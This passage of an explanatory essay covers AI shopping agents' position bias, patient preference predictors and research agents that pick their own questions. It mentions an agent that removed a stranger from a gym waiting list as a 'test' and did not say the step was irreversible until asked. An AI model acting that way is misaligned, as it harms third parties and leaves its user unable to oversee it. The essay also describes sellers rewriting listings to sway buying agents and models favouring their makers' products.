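with the sum running over all eight products. If the products are identical, only position affects the scores. For Claude, the top row adds 1.22 compared with the bottom row, and the second column adds 0.56 compared with the fourth. A product in the second place of the top row is therefore exp(1.78), or about six times, as likely to sell as the same product in the bottom right corner.

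The table applies this formula to eight identical products, using the researchers' estimates. An agent that ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Best position | Chance of selection | Worst position | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | Bottom row, first | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | Bottom row, third | 4% |
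| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | Bottom row, second | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but only GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first product, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the first potion in the potion game. With Claude or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price and sell just as much. With Gemini, the same move was worth about 17% of the price.

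Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a ranked list in text, so it did not come from how the models read images.

In separate tests, the newest models almost never failed to follow a shopper's instruction about budget, colour or brand. They were less reliable when the shopper gave no instruction and one product was plainly the best. When products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. These choices were mistakes, unlike a preference among fitness watches with different strengths.

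In that category, Claude bought one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two AI models bought it about 25% of the time. The shopper's unstated preferences were the same in each case, so the difference came from the agent. Purchases can also change when a company updates its model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A user who kept sending the same request would have started getting different purchases, even though their own preferences hadn't changed.

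### Newer tests and human shoppers

Later research suggests that position bias is common but varies in strength. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found it mainly when models used less reasoning effort. In every model that had a penalty for products in the middle of a list, more effort reduced it. In the potion game, by contrast, a larger reasoning budget barely changed GPT-5's choice of goal. A user can benefit from the extra reasoning only if the agent's supplier pays for it or lets them turn it on.

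In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The figure rose to about 65% when the product descriptions gave it little else to base a choice on. When the agent saw pictures of the products, it chose almost entirely by position.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Across the models it tested, moving a hotel from first place to a lower position made it 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to be recommended. Position barely affected most models, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, first place gave a hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

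Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers, so their experiment can't show whether delegating a purchase makes position bias worse. People also favour what they see first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and models directly, with options in random order, and found more position bias in people than in most of the models. Delegating a purchase may therefore reduce the effect of position bias on the choice.

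But the two biases affect a market differently. Human shoppers differ in their habits, so some of their quirks cancel out. If millions of people use the same model and leave the same things unsaid, their purchases all lean the same way. In the stapler category of Allouah and colleagues' study, the agents never bought some brands.

### Sellers and suppliers

Sellers can exploit a buying agent's predictable habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest it could help a great deal. With Gemini as the buyer, one phone case gained 24 percentage points of market share from the new description alone.

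A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of being selected when its position stayed the same, but an "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The agents seem to give more weight to the shop's claims than to a seller's, though the shop may have its own reasons for recommending a product.

The company that supplies the agent also has interests. It may earn money from advertisers or want to sell its own products. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant serves a single user, unlike a human agent, who may have several clients and conflicting incentives. That describes whom the assistant works for during an errand, but the supplier may still have these other interests.

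*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Many more people chose sponsored e-books when an AI tried to persuade them in conversation than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. Researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the books' quality can't explain the difference. But when participants could exchange their book for a dollar, those in the persuasion group were not significantly more likely to do so. They may have been content with their books, or a dollar may have been too little to reveal any regret.

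Models may also favour their makers' products. When Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked models to recommend a coding agent, Anthropic's models tended to suggest Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to suggest Codex, with exceptions such as GPT models that recommended Claude. The companies didn't necessarily intend this, since a model may have seen more about its maker's tools in training. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, which describes experiments on the same tendency, calls it natural but raises the concern that people will find it hard to truly own agents that run on a company's model.

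Users can't easily notice any of this. Someone who asked for "a good coding tool" and got one has no reason to complain, even if a rival company makes a better one.

### Asking for approval

The usual remedy is to have the user approve what the agent does. ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that involve outside services or other users. Products differ in how much approval they require. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents that companies have released, reports that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet worked on its own once a user had started it.

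Asking Andrew for approval would have helped only if the agent had described the result of its action. He would probably have said no to "Remove another member from the waiting list?" But the agent was treating the removal as a test. If it had asked "Test whether the booking system checks cancellations?", he might well have agreed without realising that a stranger would lose their place.

Repeated requests also encourage people to stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times during an errand, and 39 of the requests are for harmless steps such as opening a page. The user learns to expect that the answer is yes. Reading each request for 15 seconds would take ten minutes, longer than most people need to book a gym class themselves. The user delegated the errand to avoid that effort, so they have good reason to approve requests without reading them. The record will then show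 that they approved the one harmful step, even though they never really considered it.

Even a careful user sees only what the agent proposes. Someone asked to approve a fitness watch can check its price and rating, but not whether the agent would have chosen another watch if the shop had arranged its page differently. Approval lets users veto the agent's choice but doesn't show them the priorities behind it.

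Fewer requests at more important moments should work better. Yang and colleagues suggest that high-stakes or irreversible tasks may need more human supervision. But this depends on the agent recognising which steps are irreversible, and Andrew's agent didn't tell him that it couldn't restore the stranger's place until he asked. So some limits are safer outside the agent. If the booking software had let members cancel only their own places, neither Andrew nor his agent would have needed to think about the risk of cancelling someone else's.

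An agent could also ask the user about their priorities before starting. The shopping experiments support this, since agents followed stated requirements far more reliably than they guessed unstated ones. Asking a traveller once whether they would leave a day early to save money could help more than asking them to approve a dozen clicks.

But whoever picks the questions has some influence over the answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this risk with simulated shoppers. An agent that asks about battery life and never mentions price, for example, could lead a user towards expensive phones while appearing to do exactly what they asked. Because the shoppers were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens or how much people lose by it.

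### What people gain by leaving things unsaid

An agent that never guessed what its user left unsaid would be almost useless. Andrew wanted to avoid a chore, and specifying every condition would have been about as much work as making the booking himself. For most errands, a wrong guess also does little harm. Someone who dislikes the toothpaste their agent bought can name another brand next time.

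Agents can also systematically search more products than people have patience for, and Allouah and colleagues expect this to reduce the effort of finding them. A person who looks at only one page of results is also letting something else, the shop's ranking, decide what they consider.

Delegating the whole purchase may even be better than asking for recommendations. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses an assistant that ranks the best product first but shows an alternative beside it. The comparison can make the shopper switch to the worse product, which can't happen if the assistant buys the best one itself. The result is theoretical and assumes that the assistant already knows how much each shopper would pay for quality, so it doesn't show that an agent could guess its user's priorities. According to the paper, the overall benefit also depends on how the rest of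 the market adjusts.

The argument is strongest for people who find such errands hard. Someone with poor eyesight, shaky hands or limited knowledge of the website's language may have to choose between an agent's imperfect booking and no booking at all. An agent that settles most details itself could give them more control over their lives by letting them reach goals they now have to abandon. Some of the proposed safeguards would burden them the most, since a person who struggles with forms will also struggle with 40 requests for approval.

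Current agents may be too hard to use for this. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on the kinds of tasks that companies advertise. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their users' expectations, and the agents didn't monitor their own thinking well enough to collaborate well. The people who might benefit most also aren't the main users so far. In the Comet study, people in richer and better-educated countries were much more likely to use the agent.

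## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Unlike someone using a shopping agent, a patient in a coma or with advanced dementia can't correct a wrong guess about what they want. Someone else has to decide, for example, whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. Under the medical ethics standard of substituted judgement, a proxy (also called a surrogate) decides as the patient would have decided. A proxy who knows too little about the patient's wishes falls back on the best-interests standard and chooses what seems likely to be best for the patient's welfare.

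Substituted judgement therefore requires similarity to one particular person. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits the standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient decide now if they could?) and a moral claim (the right choice is the one that matches the answer). A predictor can help only with the counterfactual question. Even if a model could predict with certainty that a patient would have refused a ventilator, someone would still have to judge whether that refusal should decide the patient's treatment.

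Ideally, the patient has already recorded their wishes about treatment in an advance directive. But according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), most people never write one, and directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

### How well relatives predict

To test proxies, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and ask their proxies to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies. Its main result, as reported in Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), is that proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law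 would have appointed.

Later estimates are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. In one study the paper lists, which tested 60 pairs in 1997, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Talking beforehand may help, since a 1994 study of 50 pairs found that proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

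*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes proxies as no more reliable than chance. That understates their accuracy if "chance" means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a coin toss is too weak a comparison, because a rule that uses no information about the patient can be right much more often.

### The patients in the minority

Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would accept it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time but wrong for every patient who would accept. The table compares this rule with an imaginary relative and an imaginary model, each as accurate for patients who would accept as for those who would refuse.

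| Method | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who would accept | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict refusal | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Relative | 56 | 14 | 70% |
| Personalised model | 60 | 15 | 75% |

The rule has the best overall score, but either of the others would be much better for a patient who wanted the treatment. Its choices match patients' wishes on average without matching each patient's.

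Knowing more about the patient's background doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are older and 50 are younger, and 48 of the older patients and 32 of the younger ones would refuse. Most people in both groups would refuse, so a model that predicts each group's most common choice still predicts refusal for everyone. The model would be more useful if it reported probabilities. If it gave a 64% chance that a younger patient would refuse, the family would at least know that more than a third of similar people would accept.

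Errors may also harm some communities more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model built mainly on white patients' choices could therefore recommend against resuscitating some Black and Hispanic patients who would have wanted it.

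Even a perfect model of someone's values wouldn't be 100% accurate, because people change their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A useful test would therefore include asking the same people twice to see how often their answers match. It would also compare the predictor with always guessing the majority's choice, and report the predictor's accuracy separately for people who want the treatment and people who don't.

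### From population data to a person's own words

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want if they had various illnesses. They would then fit a statistical model to the answers. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, staff would enter the patient's characteristics, and the model would estimate how likely the patient was to want a particular treatment.

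Critics objected that this doesn't respect the patient as an individual, because it infers the patient's wishes from those of similar people. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors.

To build a P4, developers would collect material by or about one person, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and interviews, ideally with permission given while the person was well. They would then train an existing language model further on this material, which is called fine-tuning. Staff could describe the patient's condition and the available treatments, and the model would predict which treatment the patient would prefer. The hospital could run the model on its own computers, so private emails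 wouldn't have to go to an AI company.

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that such a model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. A family would then get a generic answer but believe it was specific to the patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call this a technical problem that depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and say only testing can settle it.

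It is also unclear what the model should predict. A person with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save their life. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to find the treatment that best fits the person's deeper values rather than reproduce that refusal.

This makes the model harder to test, because a survey records what people say they would choose, including choices they make out of fear or ignorance. When a working group described on a BMJ blog tried to build a resuscitation predictor with a university hospital, its members similarly found it hard to decide whether to predict the resuscitation status in a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted.

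### What the tests have found

The most direct test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). Starke and Jox, who had criticised the P4, were on the team. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more information about the person's preferences.

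All three models predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing on people the model hadn't been trained on. Proxies in earlier studies were about as accurate, or slightly less so.

But always guessing the majority answer would probably have done fairly well too. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* analyses answers from the same Swiss survey, though not necessarily from the same people, and reports that 65.2% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have beaten that by only five or six percentage points.

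The same analysis found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside a hospital. Those who overestimated survival were more likely to want CPR. A model that predicted everyone's answer perfectly would reproduce these misunderstandings, so staff who relied on it might resuscitate a patient who would have refused if told the odds.

Starke and colleagues' models weren't language models tuned on a person's writings. As evidence that a P4 could work, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and used the interviews to build simulations of them. The simulations matched participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

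Earp and colleagues rightly suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most human proxies achieve, but the study's 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time, the same as the relatives in the 2006 review.

Language models are better at finding what most people prefer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of fictional life stories that differed in features such as income and length of life. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86–92% of pairs.

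However, people often disagreed with one another. The correlation between two people's choices was only 0.22, which means they agreed about 61% of the time if the yes-or-no choices were evenly balanced. If a share *p* of people prefer one life, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 61% agreement corresponds to a split of about 73% to 27%. Even a model that always predicted the majority's preference would therefore match a particular person at most about 73% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that they cannot establish what individuals prefer.

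An earlier study, *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), by Nolan and colleagues, gave language models the documented values of 50 simulated patients. Reviewers scored the resulting recommendations 3.58 out of 5 for how well they reflected those values. The score measures whether a model can use values already written down, which is easier than inferring them.

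No hospital is publicly known to have used any of these predictors for a real decision. Belanger's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025) reports that, according to researchers, none had deployed one. At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was testing predictions on past cases and hoped to reach about two-thirds accuracy, according to the same article. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they were still building their P4 prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) attributes the lack of clinical use to designs that don't account for the setting, the time available and the patient's relationships, and uses intensive care for severe brain injuries as its example.

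### Whether relatives should have this help

Supporters argue that the present system works badly. Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, and many find it very stressful to feel solely responsible for whether someone they love lives or dies. Some patients have no one to speak for them. Earp and colleagues add that decades of encouraging people to plan ahead have had little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes patients' care fit their goals better. They conclude that a P4 could be worth having even if it were only as accurate as relatives.

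Biller-Andorno and other critics reply that if doctors used a model to challenge relatives or settle disputes between them, it would have to be demonstrably better than the relatives. How accurate a predictor needs to be seems to depend on its use. For a patient with no proxy, the decision may otherwise fall to a doctor who has never spoken with them, so a modest improvement would help. It is harder to justify overruling a daughter because a model is two points more accurate on average, especially if nobody knows how it performs for patients in the minority.

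Other critics think accuracy isn't enough. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, and that this understanding comes from knowing the patient and their story. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is helpful even if nobody knows why he would or wouldn't. They also point out that a language model can provide reasons, for example by citing an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

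A model's stated reason may not be what produced its prediction, but the family can check whether an email it cites exists and judge what it means. This suggests a simpler tool that finds relevant passages and leaves the prediction to people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), by Marchegiani, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary when there is good evidence of a patient's wishes and has nothing to work with when there isn't. The argument is weaker when the evidence is scattered across 20 years of emails, because a family with an hour to decide can't read them all.

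Even an accurate account of someone's earlier wishes may not settle what to do now. In Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end of life medical decisions* (2025), Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, observes that people sometimes say "I would never want to live that way" but wouldn't make the same decision in all circumstances. Earp and colleagues respond that every method has this problem, including advance directives and asking relatives.

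That is a fair defence of the P4 against its rivals, but it doesn't justify substituted judgement itself. Suppose a woman once said she would rather die than live with dementia, and now has dementia and seems to enjoy her days. Predicting her old wish more accurately doesn't show that it should override her present contentment. Earp and colleagues do say that staff should ask about patients' current attitudes where possible, and that these attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

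Critics also say that families should do more than supply information. They worry that a P4 would disrupt a decision that relatives and doctors ought to reach together. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues argue that exhausted relatives may find it hard to resist a number that seems to settle the question. Others fear that relatives who disagree with the prediction will feel they have to prove they are right.

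Earp and colleagues reply that using a P4 should be optional and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They think a surprising prediction could prompt relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own, though they admit the conflict could add to the stress. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, another of the P4's proposers, told Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that proxies and doctors could give the predictions some weight without following them blindly.

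Even a model that is no more accurate than a relative can help by showing which cases need more thought or another call to an old friend. Suppose the relative and the model are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so they agree in 58% of cases and are right in about 84% of those. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so consulting the model doesn't raise the relative's overall accuracy. The model would help less if both tended to make the same mistakes, such as assuming that the patient was like most people.

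Patients could also check the predictions while they are well. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. Someone with unusual wishes could then correct the model before its mistake affected their care. But working with such a tool might change what people say they want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a mock care-planning agent, and nine changed at least one stated preference over five scenarios. They may have been working out what they wanted, or the agent may have influenced them.

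## Research systems that pick their own questions

A system that picks research questions has a less definite target than a patient preference predictor, which should match one person's wishes. Scientists disagree about what is worth studying, and they often can't tell whether a question was good until somebody has spent months on it.

The level of goal the system chooses also matters. A laboratory might decide to study Alzheimer's disease, then to ask why some neurons die before others, then to test whether a particular gene is responsible, and finally to run a particular analysis. Most current systems choose goals somewhere between the first and last of these levels, and calling them "autonomous" doesn't make clear which level.

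### Asking a model what is interesting

A system that invents its own tasks will never run out, so it needs a way to ignore most of them. It can favour tasks it is getting better at, as people tend to do. But Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, point out that a robot could keep learning to kick a ball into a goal in slightly different positions without ever doing anything worthwhile. Researchers have also tried to write a formula for how interesting a task is, but systems that optimised such formulas behaved pathologically.

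*OMNI* (2023), from Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may have picked up some of what people find interesting. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, OMNI worked inside ready-made virtual worlds, such as a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The model suggested each new task based on which earlier ones the agent had mastered or failed.

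OMNI-EPIC, the successor, also writes the simulated worlds. It keeps an archive of tasks, starting with three that the researchers supplied. To invent another, it picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks a language model for a new task that would be learnable and interesting. A model then writes the code for the world, including the rule that rewards a robot for making progress. A model also compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it. The system revises tasks that the robot fails, up to a limit, and records both failures and successes.

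The archive lets the system build on what the robot can do. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and one with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The robot mastered 16 tasks in that run and failed six, and the check for interest rejected only one task.

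When the researchers removed the judgements of interest, the system produced a narrower range of tasks and fewer that counted as new, interesting and solved. A language model decided what counted as interesting in that second comparison, so the result partly reflects how well one model's choices match another's judgements. Fifty people also checked the system's judgements, but only on whether the robot had completed a task (they agreed 72.7% of the time), so the check doesn't show that people would find the same tasks interesting.

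It is easier to test how well a model judges what is promising when the goal is fixed, because a system that invents its own goals has no comparable measure of success. In a related project from Clune's laboratory, GPT-4 chose which saved positions in a game to explore further. Science News reports that the system won 22 of 25 coin-collecting games and the rival methods won none.

### From game tasks to research ideas

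The AI Scientist, which Clune also helped create, applies a similar procedure to research. The company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced it in 2024, and *Nature* published an account of it in 2026. People choose the field, and a language model generates ideas for machine learning experiments and scores each one for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It then searches the literature, drops ideas that others have already published, and selects from the rest.

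*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers from the second version of the system went through blind review at a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This is weak evidence that the system picks good questions, because reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

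Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford built another idea generator to compare its ideas with those of experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the generator looked up related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and removed duplicates. It then ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs ideas with similar numbers of wins. This process selects the ideas that a model rates highest, but those ideas may not work.

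### How much people supply to Kosmos

Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, needs a scientist to give it an objective and a dataset before it starts. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours, in which the system reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In each cycle, it sends up to ten agents to search the literature or analyse the data. It adds their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks.

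The researchers published the instructions behind their seven main discoveries. Some instructions leave much more open than others. The table shows four sets of instructions.

| Subject | What the scientists specified | What Kosmos had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | The conditions to study, the measure of success, and which figures to trust if the files disagreed | Which conditions affected efficiency |
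| Scarring of the heart | The measure of scarring, the datasets and several statistical methods | Which proteins might cause it |
| Type 2 diabetes | Four criteria for ranking genetic variants, and what the report should contain | Which protective mechanisms had the best support |
| Ageing neurons | Which types of cell to compare, and the aim of explaining why some are vulnerable | A mechanism |

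The diabetes instructions left Kosmos little choice of goal, because they defined what would count as a good answer. Kosmos had much more choice in the work on ageing neurons. It found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable cells of old mice than in the resilient ones. It looked up the gene and found that *Atp10a* makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. It then found that *Atp10a* and nine related genes became less active with age, and proposed that, as a result, the cells display an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells.

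The scientists hadn't mentioned flippases or immune cells, so the system chose a narrower question within one that people had set. People also supplied the dataset, the cell types and the interest in why neurons fail. Data from another laboratory showed the same pattern, though the changes were smaller.

People also decide which results matter once a run is over. A typical report contains three or four accounts of possible discoveries, each with about 25 claims, and only an expert can tell which are valuable. In a study of how the protein tau builds up in neurons, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers thought its report after the eighth was more coherent. They wrote new titles and summaries based on that report and used them to produce the final report.

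Kosmos is better at analysing data than at interpreting the results. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, compared with 57.9% of those that interpreted results. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. They also say that their tests don't show whether it chose the analyses most likely to lead to something interesting. They add that the wording of the objective affects its direction, so a scientist may influence the answer without meaning to.

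Academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that it did the equivalent of about six months of their own research in 20 cycles. Even if that is right, the estimate measures how much work Kosmos did on their questions and is little evidence about whether they could let it choose the questions.

### Whether models share people's taste

All of these systems depend at some point on a model's judgement of what is worth pursuing. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested that judgement with mathematics problems. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each person rated ten of the 18 problems and had to think about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models rated the same problems repeatedly.

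The models' average ratings followed people's fairly well. The squared correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models predicted people's averages about as well as other people did. The problems included a deliberately dull one (28 + 13), which may have made agreement easier.

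The models were much worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. This was measured as a distance, the average amount a model's ratings would have to move to match the human ones. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times, the averages are identical, but two of the three ratings are off by 30, so the distance is 20. GPT-5's distance was 21.2 and o3's was 21.9, while two halves of the human group differed by 9.5. The small model Mistral 7B came closest, at 12.4. These models mostly come close to people's average ratings but not to the distribution of those ratings.

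Models that reason at length before answering also seemed to treat interest and difficulty as almost the same thing. The squared correlation between their ratings of the two was at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A research system with this taste would tend to pass over easy questions, including those that everybody else had overlooked. However, models don't necessarily choose the problems they rate highly. Molinaro and colleagues found that most models leaned towards the easy potions when they could choose for themselves.

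The researchers also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various features, such as a simple and elegant statement, made a problem interesting to them. For each feature, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even across 50 attempts.

A system that picks its own questions must also judge questions it has written. Three of the models wrote 90 problems in total, and the researchers removed the invalid ones. People rated the rest about 60 out of 100 on average, whichever model had written them. Even the best model's predictions of these ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with them, which was not statistically significant. The models that best judged human-written problems weren't reliably better at judging these, so a model that can recognise a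 good human-written problem could still choose badly among its own.

None of the raters were selected for being research mathematicians, and competition problems already have solutions. Someone choosing a research problem also has to guess whether anybody can solve it and what a solution would lead to. Mishra and colleagues suggest that systems deciding which mathematics to pursue may need to meet a higher standard than systems that help students.

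*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A model that reviews its own ideas this way might favour sound but unoriginal ones.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In their first study, Si and colleagues asked experts to judge written research ideas without knowing their source. The experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas in practice by having researchers carry out 43 of them, 19 written by experts and 24 generated by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

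The ideas covered seven topics in language processing, such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. Each participant picked their preferred topics, received a random idea from those topics, and had three months to turn it into a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the results, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a model.

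The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the work.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their final scores were lower on all of them. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and that difference was statistically significant. The final gap was not significant when each project counted once. It became significant for every measure except novelty when the researchers counted all 181 reviews separately, but that analysis exaggerates the evidence because four or five people reviewed the same project. The safest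 conclusion is that the model's early advantage disappeared.

A difference in the quality of the work is unlikely to explain this. Reviewers judged the projects in both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. People carrying out the model's ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 in the other group, though they reported knowing slightly more about their topics.

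The way the agent chose its ideas may partly explain this. A system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those that look best on paper will tend to keep ideas whose weaknesses are hard to see on paper. Experts are also poor at spotting such weaknesses in advance. Scores from before and after the work were mostly only weakly related, and the model's ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterward.

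Si and colleagues used a model that is now old, and newer models may have better ideas, but the problem with judging ideas on paper would remain. A laboratory shouldn't rely on a high novelty score from a model or a panel to decide that a question is worth a hundred hours of somebody's time.

### Six days to answer an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom, though people still set the questions. They worked with two research teams whose papers weren't yet public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each team wrote out its central question without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agent's paper as it would a conference submission.

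The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym booking. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for running experiments. They searched the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one fault in OpenClaw, but the agents did the rest of the engineering. The researchers running the study then rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

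The agents failed despite having enough ideas. Both sets of authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration and stopped after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

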